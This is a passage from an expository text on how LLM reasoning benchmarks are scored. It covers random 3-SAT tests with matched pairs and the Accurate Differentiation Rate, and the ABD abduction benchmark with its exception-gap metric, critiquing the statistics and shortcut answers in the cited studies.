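Many of these tests use 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or", as in (p ∨ ¬q ∨ r). This clause is false only when p is false, q is true and r is false, so it rules out one eighth of the possible assignments. To make a random formula, a generator fixes the number of variables, N, and draws L clauses at random. The clause density, L/N, is the number of clauses per variable.

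Since each clause leaves seven eighths of the assignments standing, a random formula has on average

2^N × (7/8)^L

satisfying assignments. With 75 variables, this comes to about 23 million at a density of 3.5 and about 0.05 at a density of 5.5. A satisfiable formula has at least one satisfying assignment, so at most about 5% of the formulas at 5.5 can be satisfiable.

The average reaches 1 at a density of about 5.2, but most formulas become unsatisfiable well below that density, because a few formulas with very many satisfying assignments pull the average up. When N is large, almost all formulas are satisfiable below a density of about 4.26, called the satisfiability threshold, and almost all are unsatisfiable above it. The threshold's exact value is hard to determine. A method from statistical physics predicts 4.267, while simulations in Lundow's *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold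 for random 3-SAT* (2017) suggest 4.262 or less. *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (2026) proves that it is no higher than 4.2668, and cites a recent proof by Carenini that a sharp threshold exists.

In smaller formulas the change is more gradual and happens at a slightly higher ratio of clauses to variables. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) gives a rule of thumb from Crawford and Auton: half of random formulas with N variables are satisfiable when they have 4.258N + 58.26N^(−2/3) clauses. For 75 variables that is about 323 clauses, or 4.30 per variable.

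A model that always answers "satisfiable" will therefore score close to 100% on formulas well below the threshold and close to 0% on formulas well above it. A model that answers based on the number of clauses and variables could score well at both ends without searching for an assignment. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) defines a middle region in which between 35% and 65% of problems are satisfiable. Drawing problems only from this region limits both strategies to about 65%, but the designer then cannot vary the density much.

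### Twelve models on random formulas

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models and found that most leaned heavily towards answering "satisfiable". They submitted the paper in September 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, the newest model they name. Several generations of models have come out since, so the scores are mainly useful for learning about scoring.

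The first experiment used 320 formulas, each with 75 variables, at each of five densities (3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5). The SAT solver MiniSat determined which were satisfiable. The prompt asked the model to work step by step and give a verdict, with a satisfying assignment if it had one. Most models were right almost every time at a density of 3.5, but at 5.0 and above most were wrong almost every time because they kept answering "satisfiable". Only GPT-5 and o1 remained much more accurate than the rest.

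Other common measures were no better. Recall is the share of satisfiable formulas that a model correctly calls satisfiable, and precision is the share of its "satisfiable" answers that are correct. At low density, a model that always says "satisfiable" has perfect recall and precision. At high density, if every formula is unsatisfiable, recall is undefined because its denominator is zero.

High accuracy on dense formulas can also come from the opposite bias, toward answering "unsatisfiable". Zhang, Chen and Chen note that o1 gave that answer more often than the other strong models, and it was one of the few models to fall short at a density of 3.5. Some of its advantage on dense formulas may therefore come from this bias. By these measures, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model, ranked in the same tier as o1.

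The researchers also asked each model how many decisions and dead ends its search involved. A SAT solver needs the most decisions near the threshold, but the models' reported counts had no matching peak. This is weak evidence about how the models reason, since a model may make up the numbers. Accuracy is a better guide, and Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) found in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* that accuracy did dip near the threshold on formulas with up to ten variables.

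The second experiment tested whether models could recognise unsatisfiable formulas at densities where most formulas are satisfiable. The researchers generated formulas with densities from 3.5 to 4.0 and kept 70 unsatisfiable ones at each of 13 sizes from 5 to 140 variables. Success fell as the formulas grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables on. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than the general-purpose models, some of which failed almost completely on the larger formulas. Because every formula in the test was unsatisfiable, a model that always answered "satisfiable" would score 0%, but one that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 100%.

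### Matched pairs and the Accurate Differentiation Rate

The third experiment closes this loophole with matched pairs. Zhang, Chen and Chen made a small edit to each unsatisfiable formula from the second experiment to make it satisfiable. They first tried flipping one variable in a random clause (changing x to ¬x or the reverse), then swapping in a different variable, then deleting a clause. They stopped as soon as MiniSat found the formula satisfiable.

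A pair with two variables and two-part clauses shows the idea:

- Unsatisfiable: (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ ¬q) ∧ (¬p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q)
- Satisfiable: (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ ¬q) ∧ (¬p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ q)

The four clauses of the first formula rule out all four assignments. Changing the last ¬q to q makes the fourth clause a copy of the third, so setting both variables to true satisfies the second formula. Both formulas have the same number of clauses and variables, so counting them does not show which formula is satisfiable.

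The edit also makes the satisfiable formula harder than a typical one. Suppose it changed only one clause. The original formula is unsatisfiable, so any assignment that satisfies the new formula must make the old clause false. In 3-SAT, making a clause false fixes the values of three variables. All the satisfying assignments therefore agree on those three variables, so there are typically fewer of them for a model to find than in a random satisfiable formula of the same density.

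The researchers score a model by its Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR), the share of pairs in which it gets both formulas right. The model sees each formula separately. For M pairs,

ADR = (1/M) Σ AᵢBᵢ

where Aᵢ is 1 if the model is right about the satisfiable formula in pair i and 0 if not, and Bᵢ is the same for the unsatisfiable formula. Write r_S for the share of satisfiable formulas it gets right and r_U for the share of unsatisfiable ones. Because there are equally many of each, accuracy is (r_S + r_U)/2. ADR is not fixed by these two numbers, but it has to lie within these bounds:

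max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_S, r_U)

The upper bound holds because a model must get both formulas in a pair right, so the share of pairs it gets right cannot exceed r_S or r_U. The lower bound holds because the model fails at most a share 1 − r_S of the pairs by getting the satisfiable formula wrong, and at most a share 1 − r_U by getting the unsatisfiable one wrong. Even if these errors never fall in the same pair, the model still gets a share r_S + r_U − 1 of the pairs right.

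| What the model does | r_S | r_U | Accuracy | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "satisfiable" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flips a coin for each formula | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Says "satisfiable" at random 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Gives the same answer to both formulas in a pair, "satisfiable" for half the pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gets every satisfiable formula right and 60% of the unsatisfiable ones | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

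(The values for random answers are averages over many pairs.)

### What a low ADR means

With 70 pairs at each size, ADR was close to 1 for the smallest formulas and fell steadily as the formulas grew. From 25 variables on, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 0.5, and ADR was often below 0.2. Zhang, Chen and Chen argue that accuracy is misleading here because a score of 0.5 looks like partial ability, even though random guessing would score the same, while ADR "faithfully captures the collapse of reasoning".

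But coin-flipping gives an expected ADR of 0.25, so lack of ability alone does not explain a score below 0.2. A model can score that low by favoring one answer. If it says "satisfiable" at random with probability q, its expected ADR is q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5 and falls to 0.2 when q is about 0.72. A model can also score below 0.25 by giving both formulas in a pair the same answer because they look alike. A low ADR does not show whether the cause is one of these habits or a lack of ability.

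ADR can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a model is right about 95% of satisfiable formulas and 20% of unsatisfiable ones. Its accuracy is 57.5%, so it can tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but the bounds put its ADR between 0.15 and 0.20, which is lower than the ADR of a coin flip.

Most models' accuracy of about 0.5 at 25 variables is still good evidence that they failed, because the pairs are balanced. On balanced pairs, any model that ignores the formula gets 0.5 on average, whichever answer it favors. The quantity r_S + r_U − 1, called informedness, puts the same information on a scale where such a model averages 0. If a designer publishes r_S and r_U alongside ADR, readers can see both how well a model tells the formulas apart and which answer it favors.

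ADR adds information beyond the two recalls when a model's errors on the two formulas in a pair are linked, as in the fourth row of the table. If the errors are unlinked, ADR is close to r_S × r_U. The researchers also edited graph-colouring problems in the same way and gave them to GPT-5. At size 30, its recall (r_S) was 0.76 and its accuracy 0.77, which implies an r_U of 0.78. Its ADR was 0.60, close to the 0.59 (0.76 × 0.78) expected from unlinked errors, so ADR added almost nothing to the two recalls. The researchers, however, take the drop from 0.77 to 0.60 as a sign that the usual measures overstate reasoning ability.

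Other studies have found the same bias towards answering "satisfiable". *SATBench*, a set of puzzles built from such formulas, lists it among the models' systematic errors. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) tested Llama3-70B, an older open model, on formulas that were moderately difficult for it. The model gave a valid assignment for 52.6% of the satisfiable formulas but correctly identified only 15.9% of the unsatisfiable ones. Its written reasoning on the unsatisfiable formulas often consisted of trying one assignment after another, which cannot establish that none works unless every assignment is tried.

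They then reran a set of unsatisfiable formulas on which the model had scored 13.3%. It scored 10.0% when asked for another careful attempt, and 85.0% with a longer prompt that told it to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences, look for contradictions, and say "satisfiable" only after checking a complete assignment. This suggests that a low score on unsatisfiable formulas can come from using the wrong procedure, which a prompt can change. But every formula in the rerun was unsatisfiable, so the longer prompt may also have made the model more likely to answer "unsatisfiable" for any formula. Running the same prompt on satisfiable twins of these formulas would help separate the two effects.

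### GPT-5 and the runs that did not finish

GPT-5 was the only model still well above chance at 25 variables, with an ADR of 0.79, or about 55 pairs out of 70. At 50 variables its ADR was 0.35, but Zhang, Chen and Chen left that figure out of their chart because only about 20% of the runs finished and most of the others timed out.

The ADR of 0.35 must be a share of the pairs that finished, not of all 70. If 20% of the 140 answers arrived, they could complete at most 14 pairs, and counting the rest as failures would keep the ADR at or below 0.20. The 0.35 would therefore come from at most 14 pairs, with about five successes at most. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 65%. The finished runs are also unlikely to be typical, since easier formulas probably take less time.

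This weakens the paper's conclusion that even the best models degrade sharply with size. GPT-5 usually failed to answer within the time limit at 50 variables, and a longer limit might have produced a different score. The timeouts still matter to anyone who wants to use the model for such problems. Sourav and Balwani record unfinished answers as a separate outcome, so readers can see how many verdicts were wrong and how many were missing.

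A test on 2-SAT gives some further evidence. Each 2-SAT clause has only two parts, and fast methods can solve even large formulas. On 70 pairs per size, GPT-5 performed well up to 50 variables, while DeepSeek's reasoning model became unstable at 25. Claude Opus 4 failed on almost every pair beyond 10 variables, and its r_U fell towards zero, which means the model was calling nearly every formula satisfiable. GPT-5 could evidently keep track of 50 variables when the search was easy, although 2-SAT formulas near their threshold, a density of 1, are also much shorter.

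### Other versions of the same problem

If ADR measures reasoning, a model should do about as well when the same problem appears in another form. Zhang, Chen and Chen translated their paired formulas into two other kinds of problem. In vertex cover, the model must decide whether some set of at most k points in a network touches every link. In the packing version, it must decide whether objects fit into a three-dimensional space under certain constraints. Each translated problem has a solution exactly when the original formula is satisfiable.

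| | Vertex cover | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as on the formula | 75.3% | 80.2% |
| When the answers differed, the one on the formula was right | 73% | 53% |

The researchers see this as evidence of "stable decision rules across representations". But bias could produce the same agreement. A model that answers at random, saying "satisfiable" 89% of the time, will give the same answer in two representations for about 80% of problems (0.89² + 0.11²). To rule this out, the researchers would need to correct for chance agreement, as the kappa statistic does for graders.

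The disagreements are more informative because when two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one is right. These figures therefore imply that accuracy was about 11 percentage points higher on the formulas than on vertex cover and about one point higher than on packing. For GPT-5 the gap was much wider. At 25 variables, its ADR was 0.79 on the formulas and about 0.27 on vertex cover, which is close to the score from random guessing. Length may explain part of this, since the textbook translation turns a formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses into a network of 320 points and 565 links. Still, GPT-5's high ADR on formulas did not carry over to an equivalent problem.

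### Asking for a witness as well

A designer can also keep guessing from raising a model's score by requiring a satisfying assignment with every "satisfiable" answer. Zhang, Chen and Chen asked for one in their prompt but based ADR on the yes-or-no answer alone. They say that ADR correlates with how often a model's assignments are valid, but they don't say how strongly in the article.

Another study suggests that a model can do well on verdicts without being able to produce assignments. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, gave seven open models 2-SAT problems in simple English and scored verdicts and assignments separately. In one family of satisfiable formulas, a few free variables determine all the others. At 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B called every formula satisfiable but gave a valid assignment for only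 8.3%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 93.3% on verdicts and 0% on assignments. The gap depends on the kind of formula. On 50-clause formulas from another family, GPT-OSS-120B scored 100% on verdicts and 98.3% on assignments.

The Llama model called 88.3% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, along with 93% to 100% of satisfiable ones, depending on their type and length. Its verdicts were close to worthless because it answered "satisfiable" nearly every time. Both rates are needed to show this, since a wrong verdict on an unsatisfiable formula can only be "satisfiable", and a high error rate there could mean bias or just many mistakes.

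Combining the two methods gives a stricter score, in which a pair counts only if the model gives a valid assignment for the satisfiable formula and answers "unsatisfiable" for the other. Random guessing then scores almost nothing unless the formulas are tiny. But a model can still guess by searching for an assignment and answering "unsatisfiable" whenever it fails to find one, which gets it credit for the unsatisfiable formula without showing that no valid assignment exists. To prevent that, the designer has to ask for a proof of unsatisfiability, which can be very long for a hard 3-SAT formula.

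## Scoring a valid rule by how many exceptions it makes

Once a satisfying assignment passes the check, there is nothing more to score. In other tasks, many answers are correct but some are much better than others. For example, to keep the rule "birds fly" in an aviary with sparrows and penguins, someone has to say which birds are exceptions. Both "penguins" and "every bird" would pass a right-or-wrong check, even though the second answer leaves no bird for the rule to apply to.

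ABD, the benchmark by Batzoglou, scores this difference. In logic, a default is a rule that normally holds but allows exceptions. Inferring exceptions that would reconcile a default with the observed facts is a form of abduction, or reasoning from observations to an explanation.

### Repairing a default

Each ABD problem gives the model one default and several worlds in which it fails. One of the seven defaults in the benchmark is "anything R-related to a P is a Q, unless it is abnormal":

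∀x (∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y)) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Q(x))

Ab(x) means that x is abnormal, that is, an exception. We call y an R-successor of x when R(x, y) holds. The default's condition is that x has an R-successor in P, and its conclusion is that x is in Q. The other six defaults have the same shape. φ(x) stands for the condition and ψ(x) for the conclusion.

The model has to write one formula, α(x), that says which objects are abnormal. The same formula must work in every world, and it cannot name particular objects. The checker puts α in place of Ab and tests whether the default now holds:

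α is valid in a world W exactly when ∀x (φ(x) ∧ ¬α(x) → ψ(x)) is true in W.

Among valid formulas, those that mark fewer objects score better. Three more definitions make this precise:

- cost(α, W) = the number of objects in W for which α is true
- low(W) = the size of the smallest set A such that the default holds in W when exactly the objects in A are abnormal
- gap(α, W) = cost(α, W) − low(W)

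The solver Z3 finds low(W) by giving each object a true-or-false variable for "abnormal" and minimising how many are true. A problem's exception gap is the sum of the gaps in all its worlds. Batzoglou reports this sum divided by the number of worlds, so the gaps in the results below are extra exceptions per world.

When every fact is known, the lower bound low(W) is the number of objects that break the default, meaning that they meet its condition but not its conclusion. This is because a valid rule has to mark all of these objects, and marking only them is enough. The gap is then the number of objects that the rule marks unnecessarily.

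### Four objects worked by hand

Suppose a world has the objects a, b, c and d, with P = {b}, Q = {c}, R = {(a, b), (c, b)} and S = {(a, d)}. Both a and c have an R-successor in P, namely b. Object c is in Q, as the default requires, but a is not. So a has to be an exception, and the lower bound is 1.

| Rule for exceptions | Objects it marks | Valid? | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an S-successor | a | yes | 1 | 0 |
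| Has an R-successor in P | a, c | yes | 2 | 1 |
| Everything | a, b, c, d | yes | 4 | 3 |
| Is in P | b | no | – | – |

On this world alone, "has an S-successor" is the best answer. A new world has the same four objects, with P = {b}, Q empty, R = {(a, b)} and S = {(c, d)}. Again, a is the only object that breaks the default. Only c now has an S-successor, so the first rule leaves a unmarked and fails. "Has an R-successor in P" marks only a, so it is valid with a gap of 0.

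The first rule picked out *a* in the original world by coincidence. The second rule did worse there, but it could not have failed in any world.

### A rule that cannot fail

"Has an R-successor in P" is the default's own condition, φ. If a model answers with α = φ, the repaired default becomes "anything that meets φ and does not meet φ satisfies ψ". Nothing can both meet φ and not meet it, so the statement is true in every world. This works for any default, as long as the model may use the predicates in its condition.

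ABD does restrict which predicates the model may use. In the example, it may use P, R and S but not Q. If Q were allowed, the model could answer "meets the condition but is not in Q", which marks exactly the objects that break the default and has a gap of 0 in every world. This would be like naming "birds that don't fly" as the exceptions to "birds fly". But for all seven defaults in Batzoglou, the allowed predicates include every predicate in the condition. A model can therefore answer every problem in the benchmark by copying the condition from the question, and this short answer is certain to be valid on the worlds shown and on any others.

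Validity alone is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. Batzoglou similarly calls validity "in principle trivial in this task", because a model can mark every object as an exception. The prompt even describes a formula true of everything as valid but wasteful. The copied condition is harder to notice, because it looks like a real hypothesis. When every fact is known, its gap is the number of objects that meet both the condition and the conclusion, and so did not need to be exceptions.

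Some models did give this answer. Batzoglou prints examples of "robust" rules, which stayed valid on held-out worlds, beside "brittle" ones, which did not. In two of these examples, the default says that anything with an R-successor in P has an S-successor in Q. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the robust rule in one and GPT-4o in the other, and both rules were "has an R-successor in P". GPT-4o's was the only robust prediction in its example, alongside eight brittle ones. Batzoglou says that it generalises because it avoids over-specification, which is true, but it would have stayed valid on any worlds.

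The brittle rules in these examples were attempts to find a pattern. One, from Gemini 3, marked objects with exactly one R-successor in P. It made 30 exceptions over ten worlds, compared with 34 for the copied condition, but failed in three of the five held-out worlds. Another rule from Gemini 3 added "and is not in P" to the condition. It made five fewer exceptions over eight worlds but failed in all five held-out worlds.

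### When some facts are unknown

The benchmark's three versions treat missing information differently. In ABD-Full, nothing is missing, and any fact not listed as true is false. In the other two, the generator hides some of the R and S facts. A completion C marks each hidden fact true or false, which turns W into an ordinary world, W^C.

| Version | α is valid when | Cost of α | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
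| ABD-Full | it is valid in W | cost(α, W) | low(W) |
| ABD-Partial | it is valid in W^C for some C | the smallest cost(α, W^C) among the C for which α is valid | min over C of low(W^C) |
| ABD-Skeptical | it is valid in W^C for every C | max over C of cost(α, W^C) | max over C of low(W^C) |

In the first world of the worked example, suppose R(d, b) is hidden. If it is false, nothing changes. If it is true, d also has an R-successor in P but d is not in Q, so both a and d must be exceptions.

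| Rule for exceptions | ABD-Partial | ABD-Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Has an S-successor | valid, gap 1 − 1 = 0 | invalid, since d may break the default |
| Has an R-successor in P | valid, gap 2 − 1 = 1 | valid, gap 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Everything | valid, gap 4 − 1 = 3 | valid, gap 4 − 2 = 2 |

In ABD-Partial, a rule is valid if the repaired default holds under at least one completion of the missing facts, while in ABD-Skeptical it must hold under every completion. To check a rule in ABD-Skeptical, Z3 searches for a completion in which the repaired default fails. The rule is valid if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no such completion exists. The copied condition passes here too, because with it the repaired default holds under every completion.

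An appendix to the extended version of the paper defines the ABD-Skeptical bound differently, as the smallest fixed set of exceptions that works under every completion. The two definitions could give different bounds for some theories, but they give the same bound for ABD's seven defaults because, under each default, a single completion is the worst for all objects at once. In the example, that completion makes every hidden R fact true.

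### Adding worlds to defeat shortcuts

When Q cannot be used, the default doesn't indicate which objects will lack Q. That pattern comes from the generator, which picks a planted formula from a library of templates and samples random worlds of 9 to 12 objects. It is meant to keep a world only if the planted formula is valid there and marks at most one more object as an exception than necessary. Each world must have at least one object that needs to be an exception, and such objects can make up at most 20% of the world, so there are one or two of them.

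A handful of random worlds will usually fit many rules besides the planted formula, including coincidences like "has an S-successor". To rule these out, the generator collects up to 30 rival formulas that use only allowed predicates. Some are very simple, such as P(x), some are shortcuts that models used in earlier runs, and some are small variations on the planted formula. A rival remains if it is valid in every world so far and its total number of exceptions stays close to the planted formula's, typically within two. While any rivals remain, the generator looks for a new world that makes at least one of them invalid or gives it too many exceptions. It accepts the problem once no rivals remain, and discards it if any are left after a limit of 12 to 15 worlds.

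In the worked example, adding the second world to the problem eliminates "has an S-successor". The idea comes from program synthesis, where a search for a correct program can turn each failed candidate into a new test case.

A further filter compares the planted formula with about 40 stock formulas and rejects the problem if any of them makes fewer exceptions. One stock formula is "has an R-successor in P". Adding worlds can increase the number of exceptions this rule makes but can never make it invalid, so the gap in exception counts is the generator's only way to penalise a model for copying the condition.

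The procedure also protects only against rivals that someone thought to put in the pool. Most of these rivals are short, but a long formula can fit the added worlds one by one. In a problem made up of the two four-object worlds above, the copied condition has a total gap of 1, and a longer rule reduces the gap to 0. The longer rule marks x if x has an R-successor in P and either x has an S-successor or no object in the world has both an R-successor and an S-successor. In the first world, a has both, so the rule marks only objects that have an R-successor in P and an S-successor, and a is the only one. In the second world, no object has both, so the rule marks every object that has an R-successor in P, which is again just a.

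This rule amounts to "in the first world do this, in the second world do that", except that it identifies each world by an indirect description instead of a name. Its formula size, the number of nodes in its syntax tree, is 29. The copied condition has 8 nodes: the quantifier and its variable, "and", R with its two arguments, and P with its one. The condition "has an S-successor" has 5 nodes.

The long rule fails in a third world. Let P = {b}, Q be empty, R = {(a, b), (c, d)} and S = {(c, d)}. Then a breaks the default and has no S-successor, but c has both an R-successor and an S-successor, so the rule leaves a unmarked. Batzoglou calls this kind of rule case-splitting. To detect it, ABD tests each formula on five held-out worlds and reports formula size along with the gap.

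### Results for eleven models

ABD has 600 problems: 195 in ABD-Full, 243 in ABD-Partial and 162 in ABD-Skeptical. They show the model an average of 9.0, 8.3 and 6.0 worlds respectively. Batzoglou ran eleven models between January and March 2026, so none of the newest systems are among them. These are the results for seven:

| Model | Valid on shown worlds | Valid on held-out worlds | Gap, shown | Gap, held-out | Mean formula size |
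|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 2.24 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 1.30 | 2.37 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 1.55 | 2.64 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 2.54 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 1.37 | 65.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.5% | 64.8% | 1.84 | 2.85 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 3.04 | 4.01 | 6.9 |

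(A formula counts as valid only if it works in all of the worlds in the set. Formula sizes are for answers that were valid on the shown worlds.)

The first four models are almost tied on validity on the shown worlds, but their gaps differ. Opus 4.6 had the lowest gap of the models that were valid more than 90% of the time. Its gap was still 1.05, and since each world needs only one or two exceptions, it marked nearly twice as many objects as necessary.

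GPT-5.4 came much closer to the minimum, with formulas several times as long. In ABD-Full, its valid formulas averaged 106 nodes and a gap of 0.13, and fewer than a quarter of its formulas remained valid on the held-out worlds. Among the first five models in the table, those with lower gaps on the shown worlds almost always had lower survival rates on the held-out worlds. GPT-5.4's validity on the shown worlds includes formulas repaired by adding closing brackets, and would be 80% without that repair.

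GPT-5.4's formulas overfit, but the model may have been following instructions. The prompt puts validity first, then the fewest exceptions on the shown worlds, and uses simplicity only to break ties. It mentions held-out worlds as part of the evaluation but doesn't rank them among these priorities. A model that writes a 106-node formula to avoid one exception is therefore following the prompt. The result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 couldn't have written formulas more likely to stay valid on held-out worlds. Running the same problems with a prompt that put held-out validity first would help to settle this.

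GPT-4o's low score also has more than one possible cause. It could have given a valid formula for every problem by copying the condition, or by repeating the prompt's example of a formula that is true of everything. So it either misunderstood the task or tried for fewer exceptions and didn't check the result. The prompt also told models to reason internally and output only the answer. Models with a thinking mode had up to 64,000 tokens for this, but GPT-4o has none and had to write its formula straight away.

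The three versions also differ in how rules fail. For Opus 4.6, validity on held-out worlds was 87% in ABD-Full, 51% in ABD-Partial and 49% in ABD-Skeptical. Where its rules stayed valid, the gap grew by 1.34, 0.92 and 0.25 exceptions per world, respectively. Batzoglou concludes that the main problem in ABD-Full and ABD-Partial is rules that stay valid but mark too many objects, while in ABD-Skeptical it is rules that become invalid.

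The paper's failure counts don't fully support this. In all three versions, more rules broke on a held-out world than stayed valid with a gap more than two exceptions larger. In ABD-Partial the ratio was about three to one. A threshold lower than two would count more of the rules that stayed valid with a larger gap. Besides treating unknown facts differently, the versions also hide different shares of the facts. ABD-Partial hides 20% of the R facts and 10% of the S facts, while ABD-Skeptical hides 4–8% and has larger, denser worlds.

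### Why longer formulas break

Batzoglou compared valid formulas with the planted formula for the same problem. Of the formulas no longer than the planted one, 85% stayed valid on the held-out worlds, compared with 28% of the longer ones. The pattern also appears within a single model, so it isn't only a result of GPT-5.4 writing long formulas and being unreliable. In ABD-Full, all of GPT-5.4's valid formulas with fewer than 15 nodes stayed valid on the held-out worlds, compared with 77% of those with 15 to 29 nodes and 15% of longer ones.

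Part of this difference comes from the rule that cannot fail, which is a copy of the condition. The copy has at most 8 nodes, so it always falls in the shortest group and raises that group's survival rate. Batzoglou doesn't report how many answers copied the condition, with or without a harmless addition, so we can't treat the 85% as the rate at which models found a real pattern.

Length may also be more a symptom of the problem than its cause. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested this on INDUCTION, the related benchmark in which a formula has to match given labels. A program shortened formulas that were already valid, keeping an edit only if it changed no prediction on the shown worlds. The formulas became much shorter, but held-out validity rose only modestly, and most formulas behaved the same on held-out worlds as before. This suggests that a case-splitting formula is still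 based on the wrong idea after it is trimmed. However, the program could only make small edits to the original formula, so it may have missed a short formula based on a different idea.

The generator's design explains the failures more directly. Held-out worlds come from the same sampler, which again keeps only worlds where the planted formula is valid. Within that limit, almost any of the objects that the planted formula marks can break the default. A rule that marks fewer objects can therefore fail on held-out worlds, unless the objects it leaves out don't meet the default's condition and so never need to be exceptions. GPT-5.4 used fewer exceptions than the planted formula in 56.8% of its valid answers in ABD-Full and ABD-Partial, and those answers averaged 90 nodes. Much of its low gap probably came from leaving out objects that happened not to break the default in the worlds it was given.

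A rule sometimes makes fewer exceptions than the planted formula because the planted formula makes more than it needs. In one ABD-Skeptical problem, nine models found rules that made 7 exceptions in total, while the planted formula made 21. If every world needs at least one exception, as the generator is meant to ensure, this problem has at most seven worlds. The planted formula therefore marks an average of at least two objects too many per world, although the generator's stated limit is one. A benchmark that accepted only the planted formula would have scored all nine models as wrong.

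Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, measured a different kind of simplicity. Their problems are in English and describe a hierarchy of invented kinds of things, with some facts missing. The model has to propose hypotheses that explain a list of observations. A set of hypotheses H that explains everything gets the score

q(H) = (average number of times each hypothesis in H is used) / (the same average for the planted hypotheses)

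and any other set gets 0. "Used" here means used as a step in deriving the observations. In their example, three planted hypotheses are each used three times, for an average of 3. Suppose a model keeps two of them, replaces "all rodents are mammals" with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and adds "all cats are hairy". It now has five hypotheses and uses them ten times in total. Its average is 2 and its score is 0.67.

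With small hierarchies, GPT-5.4 and o3 nearly always explained all the observations but matched the planted hypotheses noticeably less often. The difference remained with larger hierarchies and other prompts. One common fault was to offer an observation as its own explanation, which is valid but useless, like copying the default's condition. So models tend to give correct answers that assume more than they need to on other benchmarks as well as ABD. Sun and Saparov's score falls when a model uses many hypotheses, whereas ABD's gap counts only exceptions, regardless of the rule's length. In ABD, shortening a rule tends to add exceptions, so a single number can't rank the models.

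### How far to trust the gap

The solver picks exceptions freely in each world to compute the lower bound, but the model has to describe them all with one formula, and sometimes no formula can reach the bound. For example, if the model may use only P and R, objects a and c in the first four-object world look exactly alike, since each has b as its only R-successor and neither is in P. Any formula that marks a also marks c, so the smallest possible gap is 1, and a perfect reasoner would still appear to have made an unnecessary exception.

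Exact lookalikes are probably rare in random worlds of 9 to 12 objects, where a long enough formula can usually single out any object. In ABD-Full, at least half of GPT-5.4's valid formulas reached the bound. But most of those formulas were very long, and it is more useful to know how close a rule can get to the bound while still holding in new worlds. The planted formulas give some idea of this. Their average gap was between 0.48 and 0.69 on the shown worlds, depending on the version, and between 0.43 and 0.56 on the held-out ones. By that standard, about half of Opus 4.6's gap of 1.05 on the shown worlds was avoidable, as was most of its gap of 2.24 on the held-out worlds. The comparison favors the planted formulas, because the generator chose the worlds to suit them.

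Another complication is that Batzoglou averages the gap only over valid answers. A model that fails on the hardest problems drops them from its average. To see whether this explains GPT-5.4's lead, suppose each invalid answer counted as g extra exceptions per world. The averages on the shown worlds would be

GPT-5.4: 0.852 × 0.42 + 0.148g
Opus 4.6: 0.988 × 1.05 + 0.012g

GPT-5.4 stays ahead on the shown worlds until g, the penalty for an invalid answer, reaches about 5. That would be a harsh penalty, since the copied condition had gaps of only 2.2 and 1.5 on the shown worlds in the two printed examples, so GPT-5.4's lead there looks real. On the held-out worlds, where its rules were valid only 24.8% of the time, Opus 4.6 moves ahead by the same calculation once g passes about 2.8.

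A designer could avoid choosing g by scoring each invalid answer as if it were the copied condition, which is always valid, and averaging over all problems. A model would then gain nothing from failing on hard problems, and its score would show how much it had improved on an answer that takes no insight.

The held-out set should be easier to pass than the shown set, because the generator adds no worlds to it to defeat shortcuts and it has only five worlds, usually fewer than the shown set. A shortcut can therefore fail on the shown worlds and pass on the held-out ones. GPT-4o's formulas in ABD-Full were valid on the shown worlds 9% of the time and on the held-out worlds 17% of the time. This makes GPT-5.4's 24.8% more striking, because its formulas failed on the set that should be easier. But a rule that fails in one of the five worlds fails the whole set. If failures in different worlds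 were independent, a rule that worked in 90% of worlds would pass only 59% of the time.

The two sets of worlds may also differ in a way that affects the gap. For most models the gap rose by about one exception per world on the held-out worlds, which Batzoglou takes as a sign of overfitting. But the copied condition cannot overfit, and it also marked more exceptions per world on the held-out worlds. In the ABD-Full example it marked 34 objects in ten shown worlds and 25 in five held-out worlds, or 3.4 and 5.0 per world. In the ABD-Partial example the number per world rose from 2.75 to 4.6. Since a held-out world should need at most two exceptions, its gap rose by at least 0.8 in the first example and 1.1 in the second.

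Two examples are weak evidence, but they fit another of Batzoglou's results, that very small formulas tend to have the largest increases even though they have the least room to overfit. This is possibly because more objects meet the default's condition in the held-out worlds. Batzoglou checked that the two sets match in their lower bounds and in the cost of the planted formula, but doesn't report how many objects meet the condition in each. Running the copied condition on both sets for all 600 problems would show how much of the increase comes from the worlds themselves.

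## Testing whether a correct formula holds in new cases

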